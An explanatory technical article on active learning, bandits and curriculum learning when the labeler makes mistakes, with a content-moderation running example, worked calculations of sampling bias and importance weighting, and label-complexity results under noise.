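# Adaptive data selection guided by a fallible supervisor

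## How a supervisor's labels come to decide what is labeled next

Adaptive data selection is a family of machine-learning methods that start with a few labeled cases and use the labels collected so far to choose the next training case. Ordinary supervised learning instead uses a fixed set of labeled cases, often a random sample. Adaptive methods include active learning, in which a model requests labels for particular cases; bandit algorithms, which choose among options and learn only about the ones they choose; and curriculum learning, which orders training cases, typically from easy to hard.

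All of these methods depend on a supervisor, meaning whatever supplies the labels or scores for training. The supervisor can be a person, a crowd of paid annotators, another model, or even the majority vote of a model's own answers. Real supervisors make mistakes, though much of the literature calls the supervisor an "oracle" and treats its answers as correct. In an adaptive method, a mistake both teaches the learner (the model in training) something false and changes which cases are labeled next.

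Suppose a news site wants software to flag abusive comments. Its moderators are the supervisor, and the learner is a classifier, a program that sorts comments into "abusive" and "acceptable". The site has several reasons to choose which comments the moderators label instead of picking them at random. The most obvious is that labels cost money. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking the individual speech sounds in one minute of audio takes nearly seven hours. Labeling a comment takes only seconds, but abuse can be so rare that a random sample contains hardly any. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), describing the moderation classifier they built at OpenAI in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, reported that self-harm content made up 0.04% of sampled user prompts. At that rate, 10,000 randomly chosen prompts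 would include about four examples. A well-chosen comment can also teach the classifier more. A borderline insult may change how it judges many similar comments, while the five-hundredth "great article, thanks" adds almost nothing. In some idealized problems, choosing what to label reduces the number of labels needed exponentially.

### The loop

The most studied version is pool-based active learning. On the news site it would go like this:

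1. The site gathers a pool, say 100,000 comments without labels.
2. Moderators label a few of them, perhaps 50 drawn at random.
3. The site fits a classifier to those labels. The classifier gives every comment in the pool a score between 0 (surely acceptable) and 1 (surely abusive).
4. A selection rule picks the next comments for the moderators. The commonest rule is uncertainty sampling, which takes the cases on which the learner is least sure, here the comments with scores closest to 0.5.
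5. The moderators label those comments, the site adds them to the labeled set and fits the classifier again. The scores change, so the ranking of the pool changes too, and the process returns to step 4 until the labeling budget runs out.

Working systems often combine several selection rules. The OpenAI classifier drew its cases from three streams: random comments, comments with high scores, and comments scored near 0.5. Some systems now also use language models, which can supply the first labels, choose the cases and do the labeling, as *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes. If one model both chooses and labels the cases, a single misunderstanding can distort both steps.

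A wrong label can keep similar comments from being selected for labeling. For example, a tired moderator marks one of the first 50 comments, "go play in traffic", as acceptable. The classifier learns that the phrase is harmless and scores other comments containing it at 0.1. Uncertainty sampling selects comments with scores near 0.5, so it skips them. Later labels on similar comments may raise the phrase's score enough for it to be selected again, but nothing in the rule makes that likely. Random sampling ignores the scores. If the phrase occurs in one comment in 200, then 2,000 random labels will include about ten instances of it, and correct labels from less tired moderators will outweigh the wrong one.

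### Through the model, the payoff or the agreement

In active learning, moderators' labels affect what is chosen next by changing the classifier's scores. The selection rule uses only those scores, which depend on every label so far, correct or not. Large platforms work this way whether or not they call it active learning. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a system in which an algorithm decides which posts go to human reviewers and is trained on their reviews. Posts that it does not send to review produce no labels, a condition they call selective sampling. Their analysis assumes that a reviewer sees how harmful a post really is. Without that assumption, a reviewer's misjudgment changes the estimate used to decide whether similar posts are reviewed later.

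A bandit algorithm looks for the option with the highest reward, rather than the case the learner is most unsure about. The name comes from a gambler in front of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, who sees a payout only from the machine he plays. As Slivkins explains in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm that always plays the first machine cannot discover that the second is better, so it has to divide its rounds between exploring the machines and exploiting what it has found. On the news site, the options might be kinds of suspicious comment (threats, spam, harassment), and the reward is the severity of any violation the moderators find. The moderators then spend more of their time on the kinds that have yielded serious violations.

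Meta runs a system along these lines, which Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, set out in enough detail to show where a reviewer's error would enter. Several risk models each score a post for one type of violation, and the bandit learns how much weight each score deserves. For each risk model, and each band of its scores, the algorithm estimates a multiplier

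β = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²

where *x* is the risk score of a reviewed post and *y* the severity that a human reviewer gave it. A harmful post that the reviewer lets through has *y* = 0. It adds to the lower sum and nothing to the upper one, so β falls, and similar posts lose priority for review. The algorithm also adds a bonus to β for uncertainty, so that content with few reviews still gets some. But the bonus shrinks as reviews accumulate, and it shrinks just as readily when the reviews are wrong. In the paper's terms the reviewer's verdict simply is the true severity.

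In a curriculum, by contrast, the cases usually have labels already, and the choice is what the learner trains on next. *Training Dynamics for Curriculum Learning* (2022) divides a curriculum into a difficulty metric, which scores each case, and a scheduler, which decides when cases of a given difficulty enter training. The supervisor influences the curriculum through the metric. For example, if seven moderators vote on every comment, the classifier might train first on the comments where they agree. *Learn like a Pathologist* (2020) does this with images of tissue. In a simple version, it counts an image as easy if six or seven of seven annotators agree and hard if only four or five do. *CHUCKLE* (2025), a curriculum for recognizing emotions, uses among other scores the entropy of the annotators' labels, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of annotators choosing each label. Entropy is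 zero when everyone agrees and grows as opinions spread. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes a score for images based on response time, meaning how long people take to say whether an object is present.

None of these measures uses the correct answer. If all seven moderators miss a threat because it is in slang, the comment has perfect agreement and zero entropy, so it goes into the first batch of lessons.

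Other curricula use a model's confidence instead of human agreement. One common measure is the average probability that a model gives to the recorded label over successive passes through the data, and *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) builds its difficulty score partly from a teacher model's probability for that label. A single mistake among many correct labels tends to look hard, because the model has learned the right answer from the other cases and gives the recorded one a low probability. A curriculum that starts with easy cases will then postpone it. But if the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, the model learns the wrong label and gives it a high probability, so the case looks easy.

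Training a language model on human preferences can use more than one of these routes. Each label is a comparison, such as which of two replies to a reader's complaint is better, and a reward model fitted to the comparisons scores new replies. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that collecting comparisons often involves adaptive querying, and that many methods treat the whole task as a bandit problem. They also describe the feedback as noisy, subjective and varying between annotators.

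### Kinds of error

A random error, such as a tired moderator's slip, is a wrong label that another, independent label of the same case would often correct. Repeated labeling works well against such errors. If seven moderators each have an independent 20% chance of mislabeling a comment, the majority will be wrong only about 3% of the time.

A systematic error is a wrong label that the supervisor gives repeatedly to the same kind of case. For example, some moderators who live abroad may not recognize a local insult. If most of them do, a majority vote will usually be right. If most of them miss it, the insult falls in the supervisor's blind spot, the kind of case on which the supervisor is wrong most of the time. Voting then makes errors more likely. If each moderator independently has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of seven is wrong 71% of the time, and this figure approaches 100%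 as the panel grows. Asking one mistaken moderator seven times is no better, because the answers are not independent.

Both kinds of error are common. Markov and colleagues found that when instructions are imprecise, annotators rely on their own judgment and label inconsistently, and that mislabeled examples remain even after careful audits. Xia and colleagues note that human annotators vary in expertise and consistency, which makes labels noisy, and that they have societal biases, which skew a model's predictions in a particular direction. Replacing human annotators with a language model does not remove the problem of bias, because the model has biases from its own training data.

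*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) notes that label noise has rarely received attention in active learning, and the research that does address it has mostly studied the milder case. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) reviews simplified models, including one with two labelers, one always right and the other wrong with a fixed probability. A fixed probability describes carelessness reasonably well, but it cannot represent moderators who are excellent on everything except one local insult.

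A learner can also be wrong about a kind of case because nobody has ever labeled an example of it. An unqueried region is a kind of case that the selection rule never selects, whether or not the supervisor would label it correctly. Suppose a few readers comment in Portuguese, none of their comments was among the first 50, and the classifier scores all their comments near zero. Uncertainty sampling then selects none of them. The moderators may read Portuguese well, but they never see the abusive comments among these.

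The classifier confidently passes abuse both in the Portuguese comments and in comments containing the local insult. Sending the moderators twenty comments of the suspect kind, whatever the classifier's scores, distinguishes the two problems. The moderators label the Portuguese comments correctly, so their labels contradict the classifier and the next refit starts to correct it. They mislabel the comments containing the local insult, and because those labels agree with the classifier, it becomes more confident in its error. More labels can therefore fix errors in an unqueried region if the supervisor is competent there, but they can't fix a supervisor's blind spot, which only evidence from elsewhere, such as a complaint from the person insulted, can reveal.

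An unqueried region and a blind spot can also coincide. If the moderators know no Portuguese and guess that comments they don't understand are acceptable, asking them to label the unqueried Portuguese comments still leaves a blind spot, because they will mark the unacceptable ones as acceptable. A supervisor's mistakes can also create an unqueried region, as happened with "go play in traffic".

### Inherited and amplified error

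A classifier trained on wrong labels will make mistakes, no matter how the site chose which comments to label. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes how wrong labels enter an active learner's training data and cause further errors. Random sampling also lets in wrong labels, so their presence alone is not a reason to reject adaptive selection.

Amplification means more error in the learner than the same supervisor and the same number of labels would cause under random sampling. To measure it, the site would keep the moderators, the budget and the type of classifier fixed, and train one copy on comments picked by the selection rule and another on comments drawn at random. It would then test both copies on comments as they actually arrive. Random sampling is already the usual baseline in active learning, where researchers plot each method's accuracy against the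 number of labels, as Settles describes. The definition of amplification adds the condition that the same fallible supervisor labels both sets. Errors that both copies make are inherited, and any additional error in the copy trained on selected comments is amplification.

The test labels need to be correct, which is hard to arrange. If the moderators who labeled the training data also label the test data, a classifier that has learned their consistent mistakes will be scored as correct when it repeats them.

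The comparison has to count the learner's errors rather than the wrong labels, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 2% of comments contain the local insult, and that the moderators always pass it but label everything else correctly. About 10 of 500 random labels will be wrong, and a classifier that learns to pass the insult will have an error rate of 2%, all of it inherited. Now suppose that comments with the insult often score near 0.5, so that they make up a fifth of the 500 comments picked by uncertainty sampling. The moderators then get 100 labels wrong instead of 10. If the classifier still fails only on the insult, its error rate stays at 2% and there is no amplification. If training on those 100 labels also leads it to pass plainer abuse in similar wording, and its error rate rises to 5%, then 2 points are inherited and 3 are amplified.

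So the selection rule affects how much mislabeling occurs. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) models this by making the chance of a wrong label depend on both the labeler's accuracy and the learner's uncertainty about the case. A selection rule may also leave the classifier with fewer errors than random sampling would, if it happens to avoid comments the moderators misjudge or mostly selects comments they label reliably.

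When a selected copy does worse, the moderators' mistakes may not be the cause. The comments a rule picks differ from those the classifier will be used on. This difference, called sampling bias, can make a copy worse even when every label is correct. To separate the two causes, the site would have to repeat the comparison with a supervisor that is always right and measure how much of the gap remains.

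## Sampling bias when every label is correct

Even if the moderators label every comment correctly, a classifier trained on selected comments can do much worse than one trained on random comments, and adding more labels doesn't always close the gap. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows this with an example that can be worked through by hand.

### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta places the data on a line, in four groups that hold 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent of it. The classifier gives one label to everything below a threshold *w* and the other label to everything at or above it. For the news site, suppose each comment has a profanity score from 0 to 100 and the classifier flags every comment that scores *w* or more. The shares and error rates below come from Dasgupta, but the scores and group names are invented.

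| Group | Profanity score | Share of comments | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0–10 | 45% | acceptable |
| Polite threats | 11–13 | 5% | abusive |
| Heated | 35–65 | 5% | acceptable below 50, abusive from 50 up |
| Foul | 90–100 | 45% | abusive |

With *w* = 50, the classifier lets through all the polite threats, and its error rate is 5%. With *w* = 11, it catches them but also flags the acceptable half of the heated comments. Its error rate is then 2.5%, the lowest possible with any threshold.

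With uncertainty sampling, the moderators first label a few random comments. Suppose these are all mild or foul, as 90% of all comments are. The site puts the threshold halfway between the highest-scoring acceptable comment and the lowest-scoring abusive one, which is near 50. The rule then selects the unlabeled comment closest to the threshold, which is a heated one. The threshold moves up if the moderators call it acceptable and down if they call it abusive. Either way, the comment selected in every later round is also heated. The threshold approaches 50, and the error rate approaches 5%.

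The polite threats are an unqueried region because they score too far below the threshold to be selected for labeling. The classifier makes no mistakes on the labels the site has collected, so nothing in its training data reveals the problem. Statisticians call a learning method consistent if, given enough labels, it reaches the best classifier of the kind it can produce. This method is inconsistent because it stays at 5% error however many labels it gets. Under random sampling, about one label in twenty would be for a polite threat, and the counts would soon favor *w* = 11.

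The learner avoids this problem if its initial random sample happens to include polite threats. A sample of ten comments contains none about 60% of the time, and a sample of fifty contains none only 8% of the time. But if a group makes up 0.5% of comments, a random sample of fifty will miss it 78% of the time. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in data with many dimensions, where such a group could lie in more places.

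### Missed clusters in text

*Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007) had already documented this failure in real text, calling it the missed cluster effect. It reports that after 100 rounds of active learning on a large collection of Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents lay in clusters the process had missed. In one category, a classifier trained on all the labeled stories found 77% of the relevant ones. A classifier trained by uncertainty sampling, starting from five relevant and five irrelevant stories, found 54% after 200 rounds, though 83% of the stories it flagged were relevant. This is the pattern to expect from a missed cluster, because the classifier is accurate on the kinds of story it has seen but misses the others.

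The team tried selecting only documents that contained words typical of the labeled set, but this raised the share of relevant documents found by an average of only 5.1% in relative terms. In an earlier paper, *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (2006), the same three researchers, Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, gave evidence that no general and efficient method can both remove the bias and identify which categories a classifier has really learned.

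In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) studied how a learner can miss a class when marking different types of names in text. They built a corpus in which a rare type never shared a sentence with the common one. When the starting sentences contained no names, the learner picked up the common type but ignored the rare one for more than 4,000 labeled words, during which it was highly confident about the rare names and wrong about them. It did eventually find the rare type, but a team with a smaller labeling budget would have stopped before then.

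They also found an accidental remedy in two ordinary corpora. The types often occur together there, so asking annotators to label whole sentences brings in examples of the neglected type that no rule targeted. Deliberate remedies are harder to start because many of them require some labeled cases already, as *DEUCE* (2025) notes.

### What selection saves

Random sampling avoids this bias, but it can need exponentially more labels. The difference is clearest when some threshold makes no errors. To find a threshold with an error rate of at most ε, a learner needs about 1/ε random labels, because it needs labeled comments close to the true dividing point on both sides. Dasgupta's alternative is to collect 1/ε *unlabeled* comments, sort them by score and have the moderators label the middle one. If it is abusive, everything above it must be abusive too, and the search continues in the lower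 half. Each label halves the number of comments still in doubt, so the search needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels, or about 20 when random sampling would need a million.

Each halving assumes that if a comment is acceptable, every milder comment is too. That assumption is false in the four-group example. The moderators correctly label the comment scoring 45 as acceptable, and the search therefore discards the polite threats, which are milder but unacceptable.

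### Keeping every classifier in contention

Uncertainty sampling measures doubt with a single fitted classifier. After a few labels from the mild and foul groups, though, any threshold between 10 and 90 fits equally well, so choosing 50 is arbitrary. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner introduced a method, which Dasgupta calls CAL, that keeps all of these thresholds. As each comment arrives, CAL checks whether the classifiers that fit every label so far disagree about it. The moderators label the comment only if they do, and CAL then discards the classifiers that got it wrong. A polite threat scoring 12 would be sent for labeling, because a threshold at 11 flags it and a threshold at 50 does not.

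CAL keeps most of the saving. When some classifier makes no errors, the number of labels it needs grows, up to smaller factors, as

θ · *d* · log(1/ε)

where *d* measures how flexible the classifiers are, and θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. To find θ, take all the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a share *r* of cases, work out the share of cases on which any of them disagrees with it, and divide by *r*; θ is the largest value this ratio takes. For thresholds it is 2. Random sampling would need on the order of *d*/ε labels.

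Strict elimination breaks down in the four-group example, however. Once the moderators have labeled one polite threat and one acceptable heated comment, no threshold fits both, and CAL has no classifiers left. DHM, named after its authors' initials, tolerates some error. After *t* comments it keeps, roughly, every classifier *h* that satisfies

err*ₜ*(*h*) ≤ err*ₜ*(*hₜ*) + Δ*ₜ*

where err*ₜ* is the error rate on the comments so far, *hₜ* is the classifier with the lowest such rate, and Δ*ₜ* is an allowance for chance that shrinks as comments accumulate. The thresholds 11 and 50 disagree about 7.5% of comments, namely the polite threats and the acceptable half of the heated group. As long as both remain in contention, the moderators label every one of these that arrives. Two-thirds of them are polite threats, which count against 50, and in time 50 drops out.

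When the remaining classifiers agree on a comment, DHM labels it with their shared prediction and adds it to the training data. This label may be wrong, but it adds the same amount to every remaining classifier's error count, so their ranking doesn't change. Because every comment gets a label, the training data keep the proportions of the incoming stream.

Dasgupta writes that the theoretical formulas for Δ*ₜ usually give values that are far too large, which makes the method overcautious, so the moderators label far too many comments. To see what the method could do without this problem, he ran it on artificial data with the smallest Δ*ₜ that would keep the best classifier under consideration, a value no real user could know. After 50 labels it reached an error rate that random sampling needed about 500 to match. Selection reached 8% error no faster than random sampling did, and helped only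 between 8% and the 5% floor.

Dasgupta also describes a method that avoids this problem by clustering the pool before anyone labels it. The selection rule may choose a cluster, but the method always picks a comment at random within it, and it splits clusters whose labels turn out to be mixed. In the example, if one cluster contained the mild comments and the polite threats, one in ten comments drawn from it would be abusive, enough to show that the cluster needs splitting. The method works well only if the clusters roughly match the labels.

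### Random picks and weights

A simpler repair keeps the selection rule but occasionally replaces its choice with a random pick. In *Not All are Made Equal*, Goetz and Tewari (2019) let the chance of a random pick shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that random picks never stop. If the chance at the *i*-th label is 1/√*i*, for instance, about 200 of the first 10,000 labels are random. Goetz and Tewari studied classifiers that predict from nearby labels, such as nearest-neighbor methods, which copy the label of the closest labeled case, and histograms, which divide the space into cells and take a majority vote in each. As long as each case has only one possible label, the random picks make both kinds of classifier consistent, whatever rule chooses the rest.

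When cases that look alike can have different correct labels, however, nearest-neighbor methods can fail almost completely, although histograms stay consistent. In the counterexample, cases are spread evenly along a line and each has a small chance η of being a 1 instead of a 0, so always predicting 0 gives an error rate of η. The selection rule finds a 0 and then labels its neighbors one after another until it reaches a 1. This leaves tightly packed runs of 0s with 1s at the ends, next to the gaps, so the closest labeled case to almost any new one is a 1 and the error rate approaches 1 − η. Goetz and Tewari designed the rule to do harm, and nobody would use it in practice. But every label in the example is correct, and the random picks do not prevent the failure.

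Random picks are not enough for the threshold classifier either. Suppose the moderators label 1,000 comments, 900 chosen for uncertainty and 100 at random. The random ones include about five polite threats. The 900 uncertain ones are all heated, and about 450 of them are acceptable. Moving the threshold from 50 to 11 would correct five errors and create about 450, so the fitted threshold stays at 50. The classifier still misses polite threats, even though the sample now includes some, because the training data contain the groups in the wrong proportions.

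Importance weighting restores the proportions. In the version of Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, the rule computes a probability *pₜ* for each incoming comment *xₜ*, using the comment and all earlier labels, and tosses a coin that comes up heads with that probability. On heads (*Qₜ* = 1) the moderators supply the label *yₜ*, and the comment counts 1/*pₜ* times. On tails (*Qₜ* = 0) it is skipped. The estimated error of a classifier *h* after *T* comments is

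*L_T*(*h*) = (1/*T*) Σ (*Qₜ*/*pₜ*) · ℓ(*h*(*xₜ*), *yₜ*)

where the loss ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. To see that this is right on average, fix the comment, its label and everything that happened earlier. Then *pₜ* is fixed too, and only the coin is random. Its average is *pₜ*, so

E[(*Qₜ*/*pₜ*) · ℓ] = (*pₜ*/*pₜ*) · ℓ = ℓ

which is the loss the comment would have contributed had the moderators labeled everything. Averaging over comments gives the true error rate. The argument needs *pₜ* to be above zero and to be set before anyone knows *yₜ*. It takes *yₜ* as given, so a wrong label keeps its error and merely counts in due proportion.

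An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run when probabilities are small. For a comment the classifier gets wrong, the weighted term has variance 1/*pₜ* − 1, which is 99 at *pₜ* = 0.01. Suppose 10,000 comments arrive, and the rule selects heated comments with probability 1 and all others with probability 0.01. Of the 500 polite threats, the moderators will see about five, each counting as 100. They need to see at least three to outweigh the roughly 250 acceptable heated comments and lower the threshold to 11. In about 12% of runs they see fewer, and the site settles on the wrong threshold of 50. The scheme uses about 600 labels. Labeling 600 comments chosen uniformly at random would lead to the wrong choice less than 2% of the time.

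The general guarantee has the same weakness. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if *pₜ* never falls below *p*_min, the scheme is consistent and needs at most 2/*p*_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, which is a factor of 20,000 when *p*_min is 0.01. They therefore set *pₜ* to the largest difference in loss on the current comment between any two classifiers not yet ruled out. Small probabilities then occur only where the choice between those classifiers hardly depends on the label. When the loss just counts mistakes, *pₜ* is 1 where any of the classifiers disagree and 0 where they all agree. The polite threats get probability 1, as they would under DHM. With this rule the method no longer needs a minimum probability, and in the experiments it used substantially fewer labels than random sampling without losing accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds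 for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) builds on the unbiasedness argument to derive new error bounds for streaming active learning.

Weighting also cannot add detail. If five polite threats are weighted to count as 500, their total is right, but the sample still contains the wording of only five comments. Van Tulder and Loog (2022) argue in *On the reusability of samples in active learning* that every selection rule must undersample some region, so another classifier that depends on that region would learn more from random cases. They also built a dataset with a ring of scattered outliers in which one heavily weighted outlier could distort a classifier, though they had to tune the data carefully to produce this effect.

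### Weights and neural networks

The news site has a fixed pool and labels each comment only once. That upsets the simple 1/*p* weights, because comments that already have labels can't come up again. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, worked out weights for this setting. With *N* comments in the pool, let *qₘ* be the probability with which the rule made its *m*-th pick, and ℓ*ₘ* the loss on that comment. Their first estimator, PURE, averages terms of the form

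*aₘ* = ℓ*ₘ*/(*N qₘ*) + (1/*N*) Σ*ₜ*₌₁*^(m−1)* ℓ*ₜ*

Averaged over the possible picks, the left part equals the total loss on the still unlabeled comments divided by *N*. The right part adds the labeled ones, and the sum is the average loss over the whole pool. PURE gives early picks too much weight, so a second estimator, LURE, evens this out. After *M* labels, it gives the *m*-th pick the weight

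*vₘ* = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) · (1/((*N* − *m* + 1) *qₘ*) − 1)

This equals 1 for every pick if the selection is random, or if the site labels the whole pool.

Both estimators require every unlabeled comment to have some chance of selection. Plain uncertainty sampling always takes the top-ranked comment, so it violates this requirement, but choosing a small share of comments at random is enough to satisfy it. The estimate omits any comments that the rule can never select. At *w* = 50, all of the classifier's errors are polite threats. If those have no chance of selection, the expected estimate of the error rate is zero, although the true rate is 5%.

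When Farquhar and colleagues trained models with these weights, linear regression improved, as expected from the theory, but neural networks did not. A network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on images of handwritten digits, performed slightly but measurably worse with the weights than without them, even though the weights had removed the bias. Variants with other images and another type of network performed about the same or slightly worse with the weights. However, the digit data included some deliberately wrong labels.

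Their explanation is that two errors cancel. Active learning picks hard cases, so the average loss on the training data overstates the loss on typical cases. A flexible network also overfits, so its training loss understates its loss on new data. Removing only the first error leaves nothing to offset the second. The correction does help when the model is a straight line, which can hardly overfit, because there is little second error to offset the first.

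Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested the explanation that overfitting offsets sampling bias. They used networks that favor simple functions while data are scarce and that overfit less than those Farquhar and colleagues used. If the explanation were right, the weights should have helped these networks, at least on the datasets where overfitting was the smaller of the two errors, but they did not. Murray and colleagues suggest instead that the weights add about as much variance as they remove bias. They also object that overfitting is properly counted as part of variance, which adds to bias instead of offsetting it.

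A simpler reason may be that a network flexible enough to fit every labeled case has almost no loss left on any of them, so multiplying that loss by 100 changes little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small study on photographs, found that weights affected a network's predictions early in training and that the effect then faded, unless the training penalized large parameters. This fits the four-group example, where a threshold has to get either the polite threats or the acceptable heated comments wrong, and the weights determine which. A network can get both right if it has labels from both, so the result depends on whether the rule ever selects a polite threat.

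*Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to reweighting. It argues that weights still treat the labeled cases as independent, when each pick depends on earlier labels. Its training objective adds a term for how probable the selected cases were, given the labels at the time and the model's parameters. After 100 labels, this raised accuracy over ordinary training by a relative average of 6% when cases were labeled one at a time, and 10.5% when they were labeled in batches of ten. The gains are fairly steady across datasets, though the test sets had at most about 500 cases. It is less clear that the gains come from correcting a bias. In the main experiments, the added term favors parameters that leave the model unsure about its training cases, and curbing overconfidence can help a network trained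 on 100 labels for reasons unrelated to selection.

The weights have worked much better for evaluating a finished model, as Farquhar and colleagues expected, because evaluation involves no further training that could cause overfitting. In the experiments of *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), a plain average over actively chosen test cases gave a biased estimate of a model's loss, and the LURE weights reduced the bias to about zero. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same estimator to evaluate language models with few labels, and points out that any gain over random test cases must come from lower variance, since both estimates are unbiased.

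Uncertainty sampling can miss clusters even when the classifier is a pretrained language model, which has learned a lot about language before it sees any labels. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested a small pretrained model on a collection of social media comments, 1.34% of which were hate speech against a religious group. The first 100 labeled comments included 50 examples of this hate speech, all directed at Muslims. Random sampling and uncertainty sampling then each chose 1,000 more comments to label. The classifier found 17% of the hate speech against other religions with random sampling, but only 2% with uncertainty sampling.

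The biased start was not the only cause. Uncertainty sampling also found just 10% of the hate speech against Muslims, compared with 49% for random sampling, and it did worse than random sampling even when the first labels covered all the religions. Discriminative active learning did better, finding 55% of the hate speech against the other religions. It trains a second classifier to tell labeled comments from unlabeled ones, then selects the comments that look least like those already labeled. With every method, including this one, fewer than one in five of the flagged comments belonged to the target class. Ignoring the original classifier's scores, as discriminative active learning does, is not enough to improve results. Another method that ignores them and selects comments far from the labeled ones did no better than random sampling, and the experiments do not explain why.

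On news articles the result was reversed. Silcock and Löwe wanted a classifier to find world and sports stories but started with only world stories. With uncertainty sampling, the classifier found 90% of the sports stories, against 56% with random sampling. They suggest that the topics were so easy to separate that the classifier could learn to recognize the other sports stories from a few labeled ones.

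## Hard cases and wrong labels

Comments that are hard for the classifier are often hard for people too. A moderator who reads "people like you get what's coming" has to guess whether it is a threat, and the classifier's score for it is probably near 0.5. Uncertainty sampling selects many comments like this, so moderators may mislabel a far larger share of the selected comments than of a random sample.

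### Counting the wrong labels

For each comment *x* in the pool, let *e*(*x*) be the chance that the moderators mislabel it. Let *w*(*x*) be its selection weight, the ratio of its chance of selection under the rule to its chance under random sampling. A rule that favors some comments has to neglect others, so *w* averages 1 over the pool. The error rate among selected labels is the average of *w* times *e*. Since the covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages,

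E[*w e*] = E[*w*] · E[*e*] + Cov(*w*, *e*) = E[*e*] + Cov(*w*, *e*)

The error rate among selected labels equals the average error rate plus the covariance of selection weight and error probability. The covariance is positive if the rule tends to select comments that moderators often mislabel, negative if it tends to avoid them, and zero if selection weight and error probability are unrelated.

Suppose 20% of comments lie near the classifier's boundary, where the moderators mislabel 30%, and they mislabel 5% of the rest. Their average error rate is 10%. If 70% of queries go to comments near the boundary, those comments have a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and the others a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The covariance is

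0.2 × (3.5 − 1) × (0.30 − 0.10) + 0.8 × (0.375 − 1) × (0.05 − 0.10) = 0.125

so 22.5% of the selected labels are wrong instead of 10%.

More wrong labels do not necessarily make the classifier worse. A random sample of 1,000 comments includes 200 near the boundary, of which the moderators label 140 correctly and 60 incorrectly, a margin of 80. Uncertainty sampling collects 700 labels there, 490 correct and 210 incorrect, a margin of 280. If the mistakes are independent, the larger margin locates the boundary more reliably, even though the total number of wrong labels has more than doubled. In a blind spot, where the moderators are consistently wrong, the extra labels would only reinforce the mistake.

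### Constant, bounded and boundary-concentrated error

Theorists describe the supervisor's errors with a few standard noise conditions, which *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) sets out together. Let η(*x*) be the chance that the supervisor labels *x* "abusive". At η = ½ the label is a coin flip, and the further η is from ½, the more a single label reveals.

- **Constant noise.** Every label has the same chance of being wrong, ½ − γ for some γ above zero. The covariance is then zero for any selection rule.
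- **Bounded noise, or Massart noise.** The chance of error can vary between cases but never exceeds ½ − γ. Formally, |η(*x*) − ½| ≥ γ for every *x*. The moderators above, who are wrong at most 30% of the time, satisfy this with γ = 0.2.
- **Boundary-concentrated noise, or Tsybakov noise.** Some labels can be almost pure coin flips, as long as such cases are rare. For every *t* > 0, the share of cases with |η(*x*) − ½| ≤ *t* is at most *C* · *t*^(α/(1−α)), where *C* is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A smaller α allows more near-coin-flips.

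The Tsybakov condition limits how many comments have nearly coin-flip labels, but not where those comments lie. In typical examples, they lie around the decision boundary. Suppose comments are spread evenly over the profanity score, and |η − ½| grows in proportion to a comment's distance from the threshold. The share of comments with |η − ½| ≤ *t* is then proportional to *t*, which gives α = ½. If |η − ½| instead grows with the square of the distance, labels stay ambiguous over a wider band, and α = ⅓.

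Under all three conditions, the supervisor's more frequent answer counts as correct. If 60% of moderators approve a local insult, its true label in this theory is "acceptable", and a classifier that approves it has made no mistake. The theorems therefore guarantee convergence to the supervisor's majority opinion and do not address blind spots.

### How errors reduce the saving

Bounded noise preserves most of the exponential saving possible with error-free labels. Hanneke and Yang (2014) showed in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that for thresholds the number of labels still grows only with powers of log(1/ε), multiplied by about 1/(1 − 2β)², where β is the highest chance of a wrong label on any case. That factor is 6.25 at β = 30% and 100 at β = 45%.

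Tsybakov noise requires more labels. With α = ⅓, random sampling needs on the order of *d*/ε^(5/3) labels to come within ε of the lowest achievable error rate, where *d* again measures how flexible the classifiers are. Hanneke and colleagues proved that this rate is exact, closing a logarithmic gap that had remained for twenty years. The best selection method needs about *d*/ε^(4/3) labels, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.001 that is a tenfold reduction, which is useful but far from exponential.

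The most general analysis makes no assumption about where the errors lie. Let ν be the lowest error rate any available classifier can reach, measured against the supervisor's labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that in the worst case any active learner needs on the order of *d*ν²/ε² labels to come within ε of ν. Random sampling needs on the order of *d*ν/ε². The table leaves out constant factors and takes *d* = 10 and ε = 0.01.

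| Lowest achievable error, ν | Selected labels, *d*ν²/ε² | Random labels, *d*ν/ε² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 5% | 250 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 20,000 | 5 |

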